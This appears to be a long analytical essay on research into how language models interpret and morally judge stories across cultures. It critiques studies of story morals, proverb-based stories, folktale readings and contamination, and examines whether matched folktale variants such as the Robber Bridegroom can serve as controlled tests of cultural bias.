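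This shows that the unequal values depended on the format, but it doesn't prove that GPT-4o treats nationalities equally. A model asked to compare American and Nigerian lives can easily recognise what is being tested and pick the safe answer. For the same reason, a tester shouldn't show a model the German and Slovene Cinderellas together and ask which girl behaved better.

*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) reports that even changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" affected models' moral choices. Oh and Demberg concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments do not hold up. Khan and colleagues are more cautious and say their results don't make cultural comparisons fundamentally invalid.

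Nguyen and Ahmad's study is the nearest thing to a reply. For each model and question, they calculated:

noise-to-signal ratio = (spread over repeated runs + spread over prompt wordings) / spread between models

If a model's answers vary by 0.3 between runs and 0.9 between wordings, while different models' average answers vary by 1.0, the ratio of variation within a model to variation between models is 1.2. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases. A friendlier or more combative prompt moved one model by 2.4 units on the cultural map, about as far as some countries are from each other. Nguyen and Ahmad conclude that the Western lean is real but that nobody should trust a model's exact position.

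The ratio is a slightly odd measure because it divides by the differences between models, not between countries. If all twelve models agreed on a question, even slight variation in the answers would make the ratio very large. But the conclusion seems right, and Eriksson and colleagues' results support it. They repeated part of their study with a differently worded question and with a scale from 0 to 100, and the models still understated the differences between societies in all 12 combinations of model and prompt.

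A finding can withstand Khan and colleagues' criticism if it averages over many questions and holds across several wordings. Vicario and colleagues' finding is more vulnerable to it because they tested only one model and used only one wording of each question per language.

### What to expect from folktales

These results suggest that a model judging every heroine by its own default standard will probably rate Cinderella highly in every variant, because the individualist lean on marriage and gender roles favours a girl who slips out to a ball. A tester comparing ratings across variants would then find no gaps, even though the model's standard might be far from what people in some of those countries think.

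If the model judges each heroine by its estimate of her own society's norms, the gaps between its judgments will probably be too small, and for ordinary conduct they may often be in the wrong direction. A small gap could therefore mean either that the model applies one standard to everyone or that it adapts its standard but has too little information about the societies to do so accurately.

If newer models condemn bribery and cheating as uniformly as GPT-4o mini did, a tale about a dishonest official would be unlikely to show cultural differences in their judgments. Tales about sex, marriage or revenge would be more likely to show them.

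Testers can't derive the right rating for a particular heroine from survey questions about conduct in general, and it may not be clear which question applies. The World Values Survey includes questions about violence against other people and about the death penalty, and Tấm's revenge on her murderous stepsister resembles both. People in a country may firmly reject one and accept the other, so the "Vietnamese answer" would depend on which question the tester picked.

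An average rating can also be far from what anyone in a country thinks. If half of a country rates Tấm's revenge 1 and the other half rates it 10, the average is 5.5, the same as in a country split evenly between 5 and 6. A model that answered 5.5 for both would match the averages but miss how divided the first country is. People in different cultures may also use the same scale differently. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) describes a continuing debate about whether surveys can accurately compare values across cultures at all.

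The last difficulty is that even better surveys would measure what people think, not how a model ought to judge. Suppose the French rate a girl's disobedience 8 and the Vietnamese rate it 5. A model that gives the French heroine 8 and the Vietnamese heroine 5 agrees with both populations but judges two girls differently for the same act. Whether this respects local norms or treats the girls unequally is a moral question.

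## How models and people from different cultures interpret the same stories

Survey questions about theft or disobedience don't include a story. In three studies from 2026, models either interpret stories or write them. An older experiment with people is closer to the folktale test than those three are. None of the four had a model judge the same act in matched variants of a tale.

### Fourteen stories in fourteen languages

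The largest comparison of people and models is Wu and Piper's, from April 2026. They took Wikipedia plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country and language. The novels include Japan's *The Woman in the Dunes*, Korea's *The Hen Who Dreamed She Could Fly* and a Dutch detective story. They used translation programs to produce every summary in all 14 languages, for a total of 196 passages.

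A total of 588 people each wrote a moral for one passage, with three people per passage. All were fluent in the language of their passage and lived in a matching region. Seven models then wrote one moral per passage. Two of them, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were leading models of 2024 and 2025, and the other five were small open models. The story therefore stayed the same while the language and the country of the reader (or of the persona the model played) changed.

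The main measure was how similar two morals are in meaning. A program turns each moral into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares lists a and b:

similarity = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)

Morals that mean the same thing should score close to 1, and unrelated ones much lower, but the score is a rough guide. Two readers of an Egyptian novel wrote "The meaning of life comes from one's passions" and "The search for the meaning of life is nonlinear". The pair scored 0.83, although the lessons share little beyond their topic. Wu and Piper used three such programs but didn't have people check the scores for these morals.

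They used the scores to test four hypotheses:

| Question | Pairs of morals compared | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does translation distort people's morals? | Two people who read the original, and two who read a translation | No detectable effect (p = 0.213) |
| Do people's morals differ by culture? | Two people with different languages, and two with the same language | 0.42 across languages, and 0.011 higher within one (p = 0.054) |
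| Are models' morals like people's? | A model and a person with the same language, and two people with the same language | 0.47 for GPT-4o and Gemini, 0.34 to 0.40 for the small models, 0.43 for two people |
| Do models' morals vary across languages as much as people's? | One model in two languages, and two people with different languages | 0.54 to 0.68 for models, 0.42 for people |

Wu and Piper conclude that the leading models capture the typical human interpretation but understate the differences between cultures. They write that two of the small models varied more than people did, but their results table shows all seven varying less.

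GPT-4o's moral for the Dutch detective story, for example, mentioned justice in 12 of the 14 languages. A Japanese reader's moral was that even experienced detectives make mistakes, and a Korean reader's was that not knowing can sometimes be a remedy.

### How much of the variety is cultural

The cultural difference among people is tiny. At 0.011, it is about 7% of the standard deviation of similarity scores for two people with the same language (0.152). Its statistical significance is also unclear. Wu and Piper report p = 0.054 in their text, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, but their table gives a difference of 0.010 with p = 0.005 for the same comparison.

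Both p-values may be too small. Each story has 42 human morals, so every moral appears in 41 pairs, and one reader with an unusual interpretation lowers the similarity of all 41. The published equation accounts for differences between stories and between pairs of languages, but not between individual readers.

The first result also does not rule out a translation effect. Its standard error is 0.021, so the study could easily have missed one two or three times as large as the cultural effect.

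Wu and Piper acknowledge that using summaries may have hidden some cultural differences. A summary leaves out the dialogue, tone and detail that readers might interpret differently. But the models received the same summaries as the people, so the use of summaries doesn't readily explain why the models varied less.

### Why the models look so similar

A model's interpretations can be closer to people's, on average, than people's are to each other's, even if the model never gives some of the interpretations people do. Suppose three readers' morals fall at 0, 5 and 10 on a line. Two readers are 6.7 points apart on average. A model that always answers 5 is only 3.3 points from a reader on average, but it never produces the morals at 0 and 10. Wu and Piper offer a similar explanation for the leading models' high scores.

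*LitArc-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how readers' emotions change during a text, similarly cautions that agreement between two people isn't directly comparable to agreement between a model and people, because each has a different "noise structure".

The claim about flattened cultures has a bigger problem. People's morals were about as varied within a language (0.43) as across languages (0.42), so nearly all the human variety came from individuals. GPT-4o's high score of 0.68 across languages could simply mean that one model playing 14 people is less varied than 14 people. A better measure of cultural variety would be:

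cultural gap = similarity within a language − similarity across languages

The cultural gap is 0.011 for people, but it cannot be calculated for the models because each model wrote only one moral per passage. If GPT-4o wrote several morals for the same Korean passage, a similarity of 0.70 between them would mean a cultural gap of about 0.02, larger than the human one, while a similarity of 0.68 would mean almost no gap. The experiment therefore shows that models vary less than groups of people, but not that they lose more of the cultural part of that variation.

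Flattening is still plausible, since Eriksson and colleagues found that newer models also understate the differences between societies.

The prompt may also have made the models' answers more alike. It instructed each model to imagine being a native speaker who grew up in the country, and to give a moral that reflects values "important and widely accepted in your culture". The people were asked only for the story's central lesson, so they were free to give unconventional answers.

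More detailed personas might produce more variety. In *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026), the similarity of AI-written opening chapters of novels fell from 0.682 with a basic prompt to 0.580 with a complex prompt that included an individual biography, though this result doesn't concern morals. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that personas work best where people largely agree, which isn't the case with story morals.

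When Wu and Piper wrote the whole prompt in the local language, the morals Gemini gave varied more across languages and GPT-4o's varied less, but both still varied far less than people's. The answers also became longer, more tied to the plot, and less similar to what people wrote.

Wu and Piper replaced about 12% of the human morals because they looked too much like AI output, but people probably did write some of them. One discarded moral, that letting go of someone you love can be the greatest act of love, could easily have come from a person. Removing such answers makes people look more varied and less like the models. However, when the researchers put the discarded morals back, the direction and significance of the results stayed the same, so the filtering doesn't explain the results.

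### Which morals readers prefer

Wu and Piper also asked people from the same 14 backgrounds to choose between pairs of morals for five of the stories. Each moral came from either that story or a different one, and from a reader in either the participant's own culture or a different one. The researchers translated every moral into another language before translating it into the participant's, so that morals from the participant's own culture wouldn't sound more natural. They collected about 2,100 choices.

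Participants strongly preferred morals written for the story they had read. They slightly preferred morals from their own culture, but each type of comparison had only about 210 choices, so chance alone could produce a split of roughly 57% to 43%. They also preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones in every comparison, even when the human morals came from their own culture.

A moral's popularity is therefore poor evidence that it represents a culture. Readers may have liked GPT-4o's polished wording or found its general lessons hard to disagree with. The survey didn't separate these explanations.

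### Which values the morals express

Wu and Piper had GPT-4o and Gemini label each moral with any of Schwartz's ten values it expressed. Each cell below gives GPT-4o's percentage first and Gemini's second.

| Value | Human morals | GPT-4o's morals | Gemini's morals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security | 17.3 / 65.1 | 44.9 / 73.0 | 24.0 / 70.4 |
| Benevolence | 12.9 / 29.3 | 33.2 / 41.3 | 26.5 / 38.8 |
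| Achievement | 3.6 / 14.3 | 2.0 / 17.3 | 4.1 / 17.3 |
| Hedonism | 3.1 / 9.2 | 1.0 / 6.6 | 0.5 / 5.6 |
| Power | 2.7 / 7.3 | 1.5 / 2.0 | 1.0 / 3.1 |

The two labellers disagree so much about security that its absolute percentages are unreliable. But both found more security and benevolence, and less hedonism and power, in the models' morals than in people's. Wu and Piper also list achievement among the values that models neglect, but only one of the four comparisons in the table supports this.

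GPT-4o labeled 35.9% of the morals written by people as expressing none of the ten values, compared with 2.6% of those written by the models. People sometimes wrote observations such as "Fate always finds you", while the models nearly always named something worth pursuing.

The rarer values matter most for comparing cultures, but there is little evidence about them. GPT-4o identified power in about 16 human morals, three of its own morals, and two of Gemini's. The two models that assigned these labels were also labeling their own morals.

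### The same lesson with different plots

Wu and Piper kept the story fixed and compared the lessons, but *Same Lesson, Different Story*, published in June 2026, fixes the lesson and lets the plot vary. The researchers collected 414 proverbs with matching versions across 15 languages. Four small open models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Phi-3 mini) wrote about 13,000 short stories based on the proverbs in their original language, English or Arabic, and on their counterparts in other languages.

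The stories for "More haste, less speed" teach a similar lesson through very different characters. In the English version, Mia carelessly rushes to a job interview, forgets her CV and arrives exhausted. In the version from the Italian proverb, Samantha succeeds in a busy café by working quickly but calmly.

The researchers gave each character a power score by measuring how close the character's description was in meaning to "dominant", "leader" and "control", then subtracting its closeness to "weak", "victim" and "oppressed". Characters who act scored about the same whichever version of the proverb the model received, but characters who are acted upon scored lower, on average, when the proverb was in another language.

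The study also reports that 96% of 500 selected story pairs assigned active roles differently and that 69% shifted power between characters. These figures are weak evidence of how common such changes are, because the researchers chose the pairs with a formula that gave extra points for changes in roles and power. High percentages were therefore almost guaranteed.

A more basic gap is the lack of control stories based on reworded proverbs in the same language. Even a trivial rewording of "More haste, less speed" might have made a model replace Mia with a café worker, so nobody can tell how much of the change is due to the language.

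The main prompt also asked for "culturally neutral" stories, which made it poorly suited to testing whether models preserve a proverb's culture. Without this restriction, the stories differed more between languages, but the models' ranking stayed roughly the same.

Stories by different models were very similar, with similarity scores from 0.78 to 0.88. The researchers take this as a sign that models share an abstract understanding of the proverbs. But the score compares whole stories, so a high score doesn't mean that two stories teach the same lesson. For "Ignorance is bliss", one model wrote about an entrepreneur who learns that ignoring an AI system's dangers can have serious consequences, which is nearly the opposite of the proverb.

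For the folktale test, the study is mainly one more reason not to match stories by their lesson.

### Students and an AI system read four folktales

In *When Algorithms Read Folklore*, Soraya, Ramadhani and Bohang (2026) asked thirty undergraduates and a language model the same questions about two Indonesian folktales and two English ones. The researchers then compared themes in the written answers.

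One of the Indonesian tales, *Bawang Merah Bawang Putih*, resembles Cinderella. Bawang Putih patiently endures her stepfamily's cruelty until she is rewarded and they are punished. Some students were uncomfortable with her long suffering and the harsh punishment. The AI system's answers stressed kindness and justice.

The contrast was similar for Cinderella. One student felt sorry for her but was also "annoyed because she waits too much". The AI system described an "emotionally uplifting experience" in which goodness is rewarded.

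Soraya and colleagues call this tendency algorithmic positivity, which they define as a preference for affirming, harmonious interpretations that play down conflict, even when a story contains violence, suffering or injustice. If models also have this tendency when they rate conduct, they may score every sympathetic heroine near the top of the scale, which would make cultural differences hard to detect.

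In *Jack and the Beanstalk*, Jack steals from a giant and kills him. A student made a moral judgment, calling the ending "not fully fair" because the story rewards Jack without questioning the theft. The AI system instead described the tale's stance, fairly accurately, in an answer that began, "The story presents Jack as a courageous and resourceful character". The same model might have condemned the theft if someone had asked whether Jack was right to steal.

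The study doesn't name the model or give the number of answers, which anyone repeating it would need to know, though its methods section says that the final manuscript or appendix "should report" both. It also doesn't report how many students objected to Jack or Cinderella. As in Wu and Piper's study, 30 people are likely to give more varied answers than one system, even if the system interprets stories much as a typical person does.

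The study's conclusions about culture are weaker still. The students questioned the English tales more than the Indonesian ones, which Soraya and colleagues attribute partly to cultural familiarity. But the study had no comparison group of English readers, who might also object to robbing and killing a giant.

*The Influence of Readers' Cultural Values on the Interpretation* (Soraya, Arafah and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study that included only people, has the same limitation. It set out to compare readers from two cultural groups, but all 30 participants were students at Hasanuddin University in Indonesia. Many called Jack greedy and deceitful. Some also criticised the mother in the Indonesian tale *Timun Mas* for breaking her promise to hand over her daughter to a giant, so they judged a character harshly even in a familiar tale.

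This research covers too few readers and tales to establish how often models gloss over wrongdoing, which models do it, or whether it differs by culture. It can only suggest tendencies like this one to look for.

### Changing a tale and asking for a decision

The clearest example of a controlled change to a traditional tale comes from research on people. *The Role of Cultural Narratives in Moral Decision Making* (Dehghani, Sachdeva et al., 2009) used a story well known in Iran about the champion wrestler Pourya Vali, who hears his opponent's mother praying before a match that her son will win and buy a house with the prize money, and then loses on purpose.

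The researchers wrote four new versions about a man called Ali and gave one to each of 364 students in Iran and 48 in the United States. The students decided whether Ali should win the match or lose it to make the mother happy.

| Change to the tale | Iranians who chose to lose | Americans who chose to lose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surface: table tennis replaces wrestling, and the son needs money to marry | 83% | 7% |
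| Motive: the mother wants expensive clothes | 65% | 0% |
| Both surface and motive | 82% | 0% |
| Status: Ali is the challenger, and the mother's son is the champion | 68% | 0% |

Iranians were less willing to lose when the mother wanted clothes than when her son needed money to marry, as we would expect if the moral facts matter. But 82% still chose to lose in a version that also changed the sport. The researchers suggest that this version reminded many participants of other Iranian stories that praise sacrifice.

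The two countries differ by more than 60 percentage points in every row, which suggests that people from different cultures can disagree sharply about what a character should do, even though Wu and Piper found almost no cultural difference in the morals people drew. Asking people to judge what a character should do may therefore reveal differences that asking for a story's moral would miss.

The comparison has limitations, however. The American versions were in English and used more familiar names and sports, such as Andrew and tennis, so the groups differed in what they read as well as in culture. Only about 12 Americans read each version. The researchers also chose the tale because it was famous in Iran, which makes a large gap more likely than with a random story.

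After the surface change, 66% of the Iranians were still reminded of the original tale. A model might recognise a famous folktale just as easily after a tester changes the names.

### The missing combination

The four designs have different parts of the folktale test:

| Study | Held constant | Varied | Measured | Missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wu and Piper | The plot summaries | Language, with the reader's country or the model's persona | Similarity of morals, readers' preferences, values | Folktale variants; judgments of conduct |
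| *Same Lesson, Different Story* | The meaning of the proverb | Language of the proverb | Similarity of stories, characters' roles and power | Traditional tales; judgments of conduct; human readers |
| Soraya and colleagues (2026) | The tales and questions | Student or AI system | Themes in written interpretations | Matched variants; controlled framing; ratings of the same act |
| Dehghani and colleagues | The choice to win or lose | Details of the tale, and the reader's country | Choice of action | Recorded variants; language models |

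No study in the table combines matched variants, controlled cultural framing and direct moral ratings. *MORABLES* and Mitran and colleagues' folktale questionnaire don't combine them either.

To run the missing experiment with Cinderella, researchers would choose a German and a Vietnamese variant in which the heroine goes to the festivities under the same circumstances. They would write a version of each plot with German cultural markers and another with Vietnamese ones, then ask a model how justifiable her decision to go was. Readers in Germany and Vietnam would rate the same texts.

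## Whether folktale variants make a controlled comparison

In a controlled comparison, only the factor under study differs. The argument that folktale variants provide one runs as follows:

1. Variants of a tale type share their moral content.
2. What differs between them is their cultural framing.
3. A model judges the text in front of it.
4. Differences between its judgments therefore measure the effect of cultural framing.
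5. Such an effect is a fault in the model.

The Robber Bridegroom (ATU 955) is a good tale for examining these steps because *"The Sweetheart in the Forest" and the Synthetic Storytellers* (Refsum, 2025) compares its Norwegian variants with versions told by chatbots. In the best-known Norwegian variant, a young woman accepts a rich suitor and visits his house while he is out. A caged bird warns her, and she finds rooms full of blood and skeletons. From under a bed, she sees him murder another woman and cut off her finger to get a ring. She escapes with the finger and exposes him at their engagement party, where the others kill him and burn his body and house.

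### Step 1: the same moral content

Folklorists identify a tale type by its events, so the best defence of step 1 is that a question about a central event concerns the same act in every variant. In all nine Norwegian variants that Refsum lists, the heroine visits the man, sees him kill another woman, leaves with the dead woman's finger and entraps him. A tester could use any two of the nine to ask how justifiable the murder was.

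Any competent model would presumably rate the murder 1 whatever the culture, and the acts that might divide opinion vary more between variants. In most variants nobody objects to the heroine's match, but in one her father knows that the suitor is a murderer, and she runs away to join the suitor. One teller made the suitor one of the underground people of Norwegian legend. He vanishes when the heroine exposes him, so nobody has to kill him.

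The circumstances differ too. One heroine will only marry a man with a silver nose, which makes her partly to blame for her bad choice. In the Grimms' version, the heroine dislikes her suitor from the start. Only a few differences are purely cultural, such as one suitor's house being "at Spind, by the post road". Apart from the Grimms' text, all these variants come from one country.

A tester can respond by choosing closely matched variants. To ask whether the heroine was right to visit the house alone, they would drop the runaway and the silver nose and keep the variants in which her family approves of the match. Step 1 then holds for that act, but the tester loses evidence about culture. If Norwegian tellers often blamed the heroine and German tellers seldom did, the matched sample would hide that difference. Close matches are also more likely to descend from the same text, so they may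 add little independent evidence.

A defender of the test can accept this loss, because the test is meant to show how a model judges the same conduct in different settings, not how Norwegians and Germans tell the story. But folktales were attractive because tellers had adapted them to their own culture. Once the tester removes the differences in conduct, that adaptation survives only in the setting, customs and style.

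### Step 2: only the culture differs

These remaining details came from people who lived in the culture, so they should signal that culture more accurately than a researcher's guesses. This is the best defence of step 2, but the history of "The Sweetheart in the Forest" shows its limits.

A tester with only one text per country could easily mistake a teller's reading for her country's culture. One Norwegian tale, for example, came from Karen Ancher Huss, whom the collector Jørgen Moe met in 1847. She was a clergyman's daughter who had married into poverty, and before that she had lived in the parsonage of an uncle who owned 319 books, some of them in English. Her tales are full of palaces, lilies and sandy beaches that don't resemble the Norwegian countryside, and she may have learned them from a foreign book. Moe's manuscript even has a parrot where the printed text has only "a wondrous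 bird". With many tellers from each country, such quirks would tend to average out.

Some cultural details are also part of the moral content. In rural Norway until the mid-nineteenth century, young men visited young women at night and lay beside them, fully clothed, to talk. A woman who had settled on a suitor then went to inspect the home he could offer. Refsum concludes that the heroine's visit would not have surprised the original audience. The same visit would be scandalous in a place where engaged women never visit men.

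Readers from each culture can point out which details matter in this way. With their help, a tester may find pairs of texts for which step 2 is true, but step 2 isn't true of variants in general.

### Step 3: the model judges the text in front of it

The prompt contains the whole tale, which supports step 3 because the model doesn't need to remember it. But the model also uses what it learned in training, which may include the tale or commentary on it, a problem researchers call contamination. Contamination is probably far worse for famous European versions, because Perrault's and the Grimms' tales have appeared in many editions, school lessons and essays, while a villager's telling may exist only in an archive. Most leading developers keep their training data private, so outsiders can't check which versions it includes.

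Contamination could distort the test in two ways. The model might repeat critics' praise for the German Cinderella but judge the Slovene one from the text alone, or it might fill gaps in an unfamiliar variant with details from a famous one. Either could produce a difference in ratings unrelated to how the model treats Germans and Slovenes.

Models know folklore unevenly. In *Do Large Language Models Know Folktales?*, Tsutsumi and Jinnai (2025) tested 31 models on yokai, the supernatural creatures of Japanese folktales. They had GPT-4o write multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia articles, then checked the questions by hand and kept 809. One question was which date the Ippondatara is most likely to appear on (December 20). The best models scored about 64%, compared with 25% for guessing.

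Llama 3 8B scored 48%, and a version trained further on Japanese text scored 61%, so the extra training seemed to help. But the larger Llama 3.3 70B, trained mainly on English, did as well as the best Japanese models. One large Japanese model correctly answered 79% of the 19 questions about Kyushu but only 40% of the 15 about Okinawa, which was once a separate kingdom. With so few questions, this gap is only suggestive.

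The yokai study is indirect evidence about step 3 because it tests facts, not judgments. It also has no matching questions about European tales, so it can't show that models know those tales better.

Refsum's experiment comes closer, because it shows a famous version displacing a less famous one. In September 2025, Refsum asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude in Norwegian to tell the tale, identifying it by either its title or its type number, and collected 32 results. Prompts with the title mostly produced invented stories, some with motifs from better-known Norwegian tales about a heroine and an enchanted bear. Prompts with the type number produced stories much like the Grimms'.

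The suitor's house is splendid in every Norwegian variant, but the chatbots nearly always made it gloomy, as the Grimms did. They also made the heroine dislike or distrust her suitor, another detail from the Grimms. The Norwegian elements in their stories were mostly props. DeepSeek's output described its non-violent punishments as suited to "a Norwegian context", although the printed Norwegian tale ends with a killing and a fire.

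Such changes could affect moral judgments. A woman who ignores her unease and walks into a gloomy house seems more reckless than one deceived by a splendid house. If a model read the Norwegian text and still assumed the Grimms' details, it would be judging the Grimms' character instead of the Norwegian one. But Refsum gave the chatbots no text to read and didn't ask them to judge anyone. A model with the tale in its prompt may well follow the details given there.

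Models may also remember fixed texts better than tale types. In *Multilingual in Name Only?*, Adeeba, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1, Qwen-3-Max and DeepSeek-3.1 a series of titles and asked for stories in Urdu. All three models reproduced the full plot of The Tortoise and the Hare. None reproduced any of the five classic Urdu stories that the researchers compared with the originals. One of these, "Cold Meat", is about the trauma of the partition of India, but the title was taken literally.

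The models also failed to reproduce The Fool Donkey, a fable with many variants in South Asia and elsewhere. Adeeba and colleagues suggest that this is because no single version dominates the training data. One fable is weak evidence, but if they are right, the danger for a Cinderella test comes from Perrault's and the Grimms' texts in particular, and a tale type without a famous version would be safer.

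The best evidence about models that are given the text comes from riddles. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) took 30 popular riddles and removed the trick from each. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is no puzzle.

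| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.9% correct | 50.7% correct |
| 100 people | 50.5% correct | 80.5% correct |

Models did worse on an altered riddle the better they had memorised the original. A villager's version of Cinderella also changes details of a familiar story, and a model might miss those changes in the same way.

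*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports a similar result for moral questions. Four older models, including GPT-4o mini, made little moral distinction between campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners and campaigning to free rightfully convicted ones, while people made a large one. Newer models and models that reason at length may read more carefully. The models in the riddle study did not reason at length. Until someone repeats these experiments with folktales, step 3 is an assumption that testers have to check for each model and tale.

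One option is to screen out texts that the models already know. *ANIMASK* (2026), a study of role play in simulated stories, tested whether a model could identify a story from its opening, fill in a hidden name, continue a passage word for word, predict the ending, or recognise the title. It kept only stories for which none of these five checks showed memory of the text.

These checks would detect whether a model had memorised a particular text, but not whether it knew the usual plot of that type of tale. The researchers kept stories whose endings a model could guess from the conventions of the genre. With folktales, such guessing is part of the problem, because a model that knows the usual Cinderella plot can fill gaps in a variant it has never seen.

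People don't judge only the text in front of them either. In the Iranian experiment, Dehghani and colleagues asked whether an athlete should lose on purpose to help an opponent, but never showed participants the traditional tale behind the scenario. Of those who were reminded of that tale, 76% said he should lose and 20% said he should win. The researchers suggest that people from different cultures may disagree partly because they remember different stories. A model that draws on remembered tales may therefore be judging somewhat as people do, but the tester still can't attribute its answer to the text's cultural framing.

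### Step 4: differences measure the effect of framing

Step 4 follows from the first three only if nothing else affects the ratings. But models change their answers even after trivial edits, and studies usually measure this with edits much smaller than the differences between folktale variants. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva edited Reddit posts, they allowed each edit to change only one irrelevant detail and at most about 10% of the text. Two variants of a folktale may not share a single sentence.

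As with story morals, a fairer baseline is the difference between two texts from the same country. Suppose ratings of the heroine's visit differ by 1.7 points on average between a Norwegian and a German text, and by 1.4 points between two texts from the same country. Only the extra 0.3 points could reflect a difference between the countries.

Even those 0.3 points may not come from the framing. If most German tellers made the house gloomy, as the Grimms did, German heroines would have had more warning than Norwegian ones, and a model could reasonably give their decision to go in a lower rating. Unedited variants can show that a model judges the tales of two traditions differently, but not that cultural framing is the reason.

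### Step 5: a change of judgment is a fault

Suppose a tester has dealt with all these problems, and a model still rates a Norwegian woman's visit to her suitor's house 8 and a Korean woman's 5. There are at least three possible explanations:

| Explanation | What the model is doing | How to check | Is it a fault? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Double standard | Judging the Korean woman more harshly for the same act with the same local meaning | State the same custom in both texts and see whether the gap remains | Yes |
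| Local meaning | Assuming that the visit is normal in Norway and defies custom in Korea | State the same custom in both texts and see whether the gap disappears | Not if the assumption is correct and relevant |
| The tale's stance | Repeating the narrator's blame for the Korean woman | Remove the narrator's comments, or ask about the stance separately | It answers the wrong question, but this isn't cultural bias |

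Research on people shows how easily a difference in local meaning can look like a difference in moral standards. In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) presented short invented stories to 322 people in ten societies, eight of them small and traditional. The stories were about stealing, hitting someone, poisoning a well and eating forbidden food. In some, the wrongdoer acted on purpose or had a motive, and in others, the wrongdoer acted by accident or had a reason not to do it.

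An intention or motive multiplied the odds of a one-step harsher judgment by 5 overall, by 20 for theft, and by only 1.5 for forbidden food. Intentions mattered most in the two Western communities, Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and had no clear overall effect among the Himba of southern Africa or on the Fijian island of Yasawa.

Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, argue that this doesn't mean Yasawans disregard intentions. Every society in the study, including Yasawa, made allowances for a man who hit someone in self-defence or to get past and put out a fire. Where water is scarce, people may also think it reckless to put anything into a shared well, so an honest mistake is no excuse. They would then be applying an ordinary rule about carelessness to local conditions.

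*The causal cognition of wrong doing* (Astuti and Bloch, 2015) describes a similar case in Madagascar. People there believe that incest brings disaster on a whole community, even if the couple didn't know they were related. They understand that such a couple meant no harm, but they worry about the consequences. A model that judged an unknowing couple more severely in a Malagasy tale might be taking this belief into account. Whether it should is a separate question, because incest doesn't actually cause disasters such as crop failure.

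People's judgments also depend on who is involved. In a second experiment, Dehghani and colleagues asked Iranians and Americans whether a boy soldier in the Bosnian war should kill himself to stop a convoy of enemy buses. Half of the Iranians chose the sacrifice when the text didn't mention his side, but only 30% did when he was a Serb facing Bosnians. The American figures were 33% and 22%, a difference that could easily be due to chance in such a small group. The researchers connect the Iranian drop with the value of defending Muslim land. The drop could be seen as a double standard, though the participants might answer that the two sides' causes weren't equally good.

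According to *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, people tend to condemn a wrong less if it happened far away or long ago, or if local authorities accept it. A model that was lenient towards a heroine from a distant place or time would resemble people in this respect. The resemblance wouldn't make the leniency right, because people can have double standards too.

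Whether a model ought to adapt to local norms depends partly on whether any moral standards apply to everyone. Universalists hold that some do, so the same act in the same circumstances deserves the same judgment anywhere. Barrett and colleagues' results offer this view some support. In one of their stories, a man hits a weak person to toughen him up and believes this is praiseworthy. His belief didn't excuse him in any of the ten societies. But in the story his own community disagreed with him, so the experiment doesn't show how people would judge him if everyone around him approved.

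Universalists also have to show that their standards aren't simply those of their own society. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* describes this objection to psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral reasoning, which placed abstract principles near the top. People from collectivist societies ranked lower because they appealed to convention more often, and critics argued that the ranking itself was Western. A model could make the same mistake by rating every heroine who obeys her parents lower, and comparing variants wouldn't reveal it.

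A relativist holds that right and wrong depend on a society's norms, so a model should judge a Norwegian heroine by Norwegian norms. This explains how her visit can be proper in one place and improper in another. But the tester then has to decide whose norms count. Huss's listeners in 1847 and Norwegians today would probably disagree about the visit, just as Vietnamese editors and scholars disagree about Tấm's revenge. Relativism also seems to imply that the suitor's murders would be right in a society that approved of them, and few people accept that conclusion.

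The universalist and the relativist both expect equal ratings if both texts state that engaged women in the village customarily visit their suitors' homes and that nobody disapproves. The universalist expects them because the acts and circumstances are the same, and the relativist because the norms are the same. If the model still gives the Norwegian woman 8 and the Korean woman 5, both can call that a fault.

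### The argument that survives

A narrower version of the argument withstands these objections:

1. Two versions of a story describe the same act, in circumstances that readers from both cultures consider morally equivalent.
2. The versions differ only in cultural markers that the experimenter changed on purpose.
3. The model shows no sign of answering from a better-known version.
4. A gap clearly larger than the gaps between equivalent versions therefore measures how the markers affect the model's judgment of that act.
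5. The effect is a fault if it remains when both versions state the same customs and norms.

Variants as collectors recorded them rarely meet these conditions. They can supply the stories, but researchers have to edit them to control the comparison, as in the repaired design in the next section.

The main alternatives to folktale variants are translated dilemmas and invented vignettes. Translation usually changes the moral content less than retelling a folktale in another culture does, but models may have learned a famous dilemma as thoroughly as the Grimms' tales. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) compared the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley to save lives, with an equivalent story about an air crash. Most of the models responded inconsistently to the two.

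An invented vignette avoids that problem, and the experimenter controls every word, but the same words can describe different situations to different readers. In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment* (Cognition and Culture), the anthropologist Dan Sperber raised this objection to Barrett and colleagues' study. The theft in their story is between strangers, but nearly all Yasawans know each other, and they find stealing from a luxury resort more acceptable than from a fellow villager. Clark Barrett replied that differences in interpretation might explain some or even all of the variation, and that the team had accepted that risk to compare many societies.

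| Material | Control of moral content | Risk that models know the text | Source of the cultural details |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited variants | Poor | High for famous versions | Tellers and collectors |
| Edited variants | Good, if readers from each culture check them | Lower, but models may still know the type | Tellers, with changes by the experimenter |
| Translated dilemmas | Usually good | High for famous dilemmas | Mostly the original culture |
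| Invented vignettes | Best | Low while unpublished | The experimenter |

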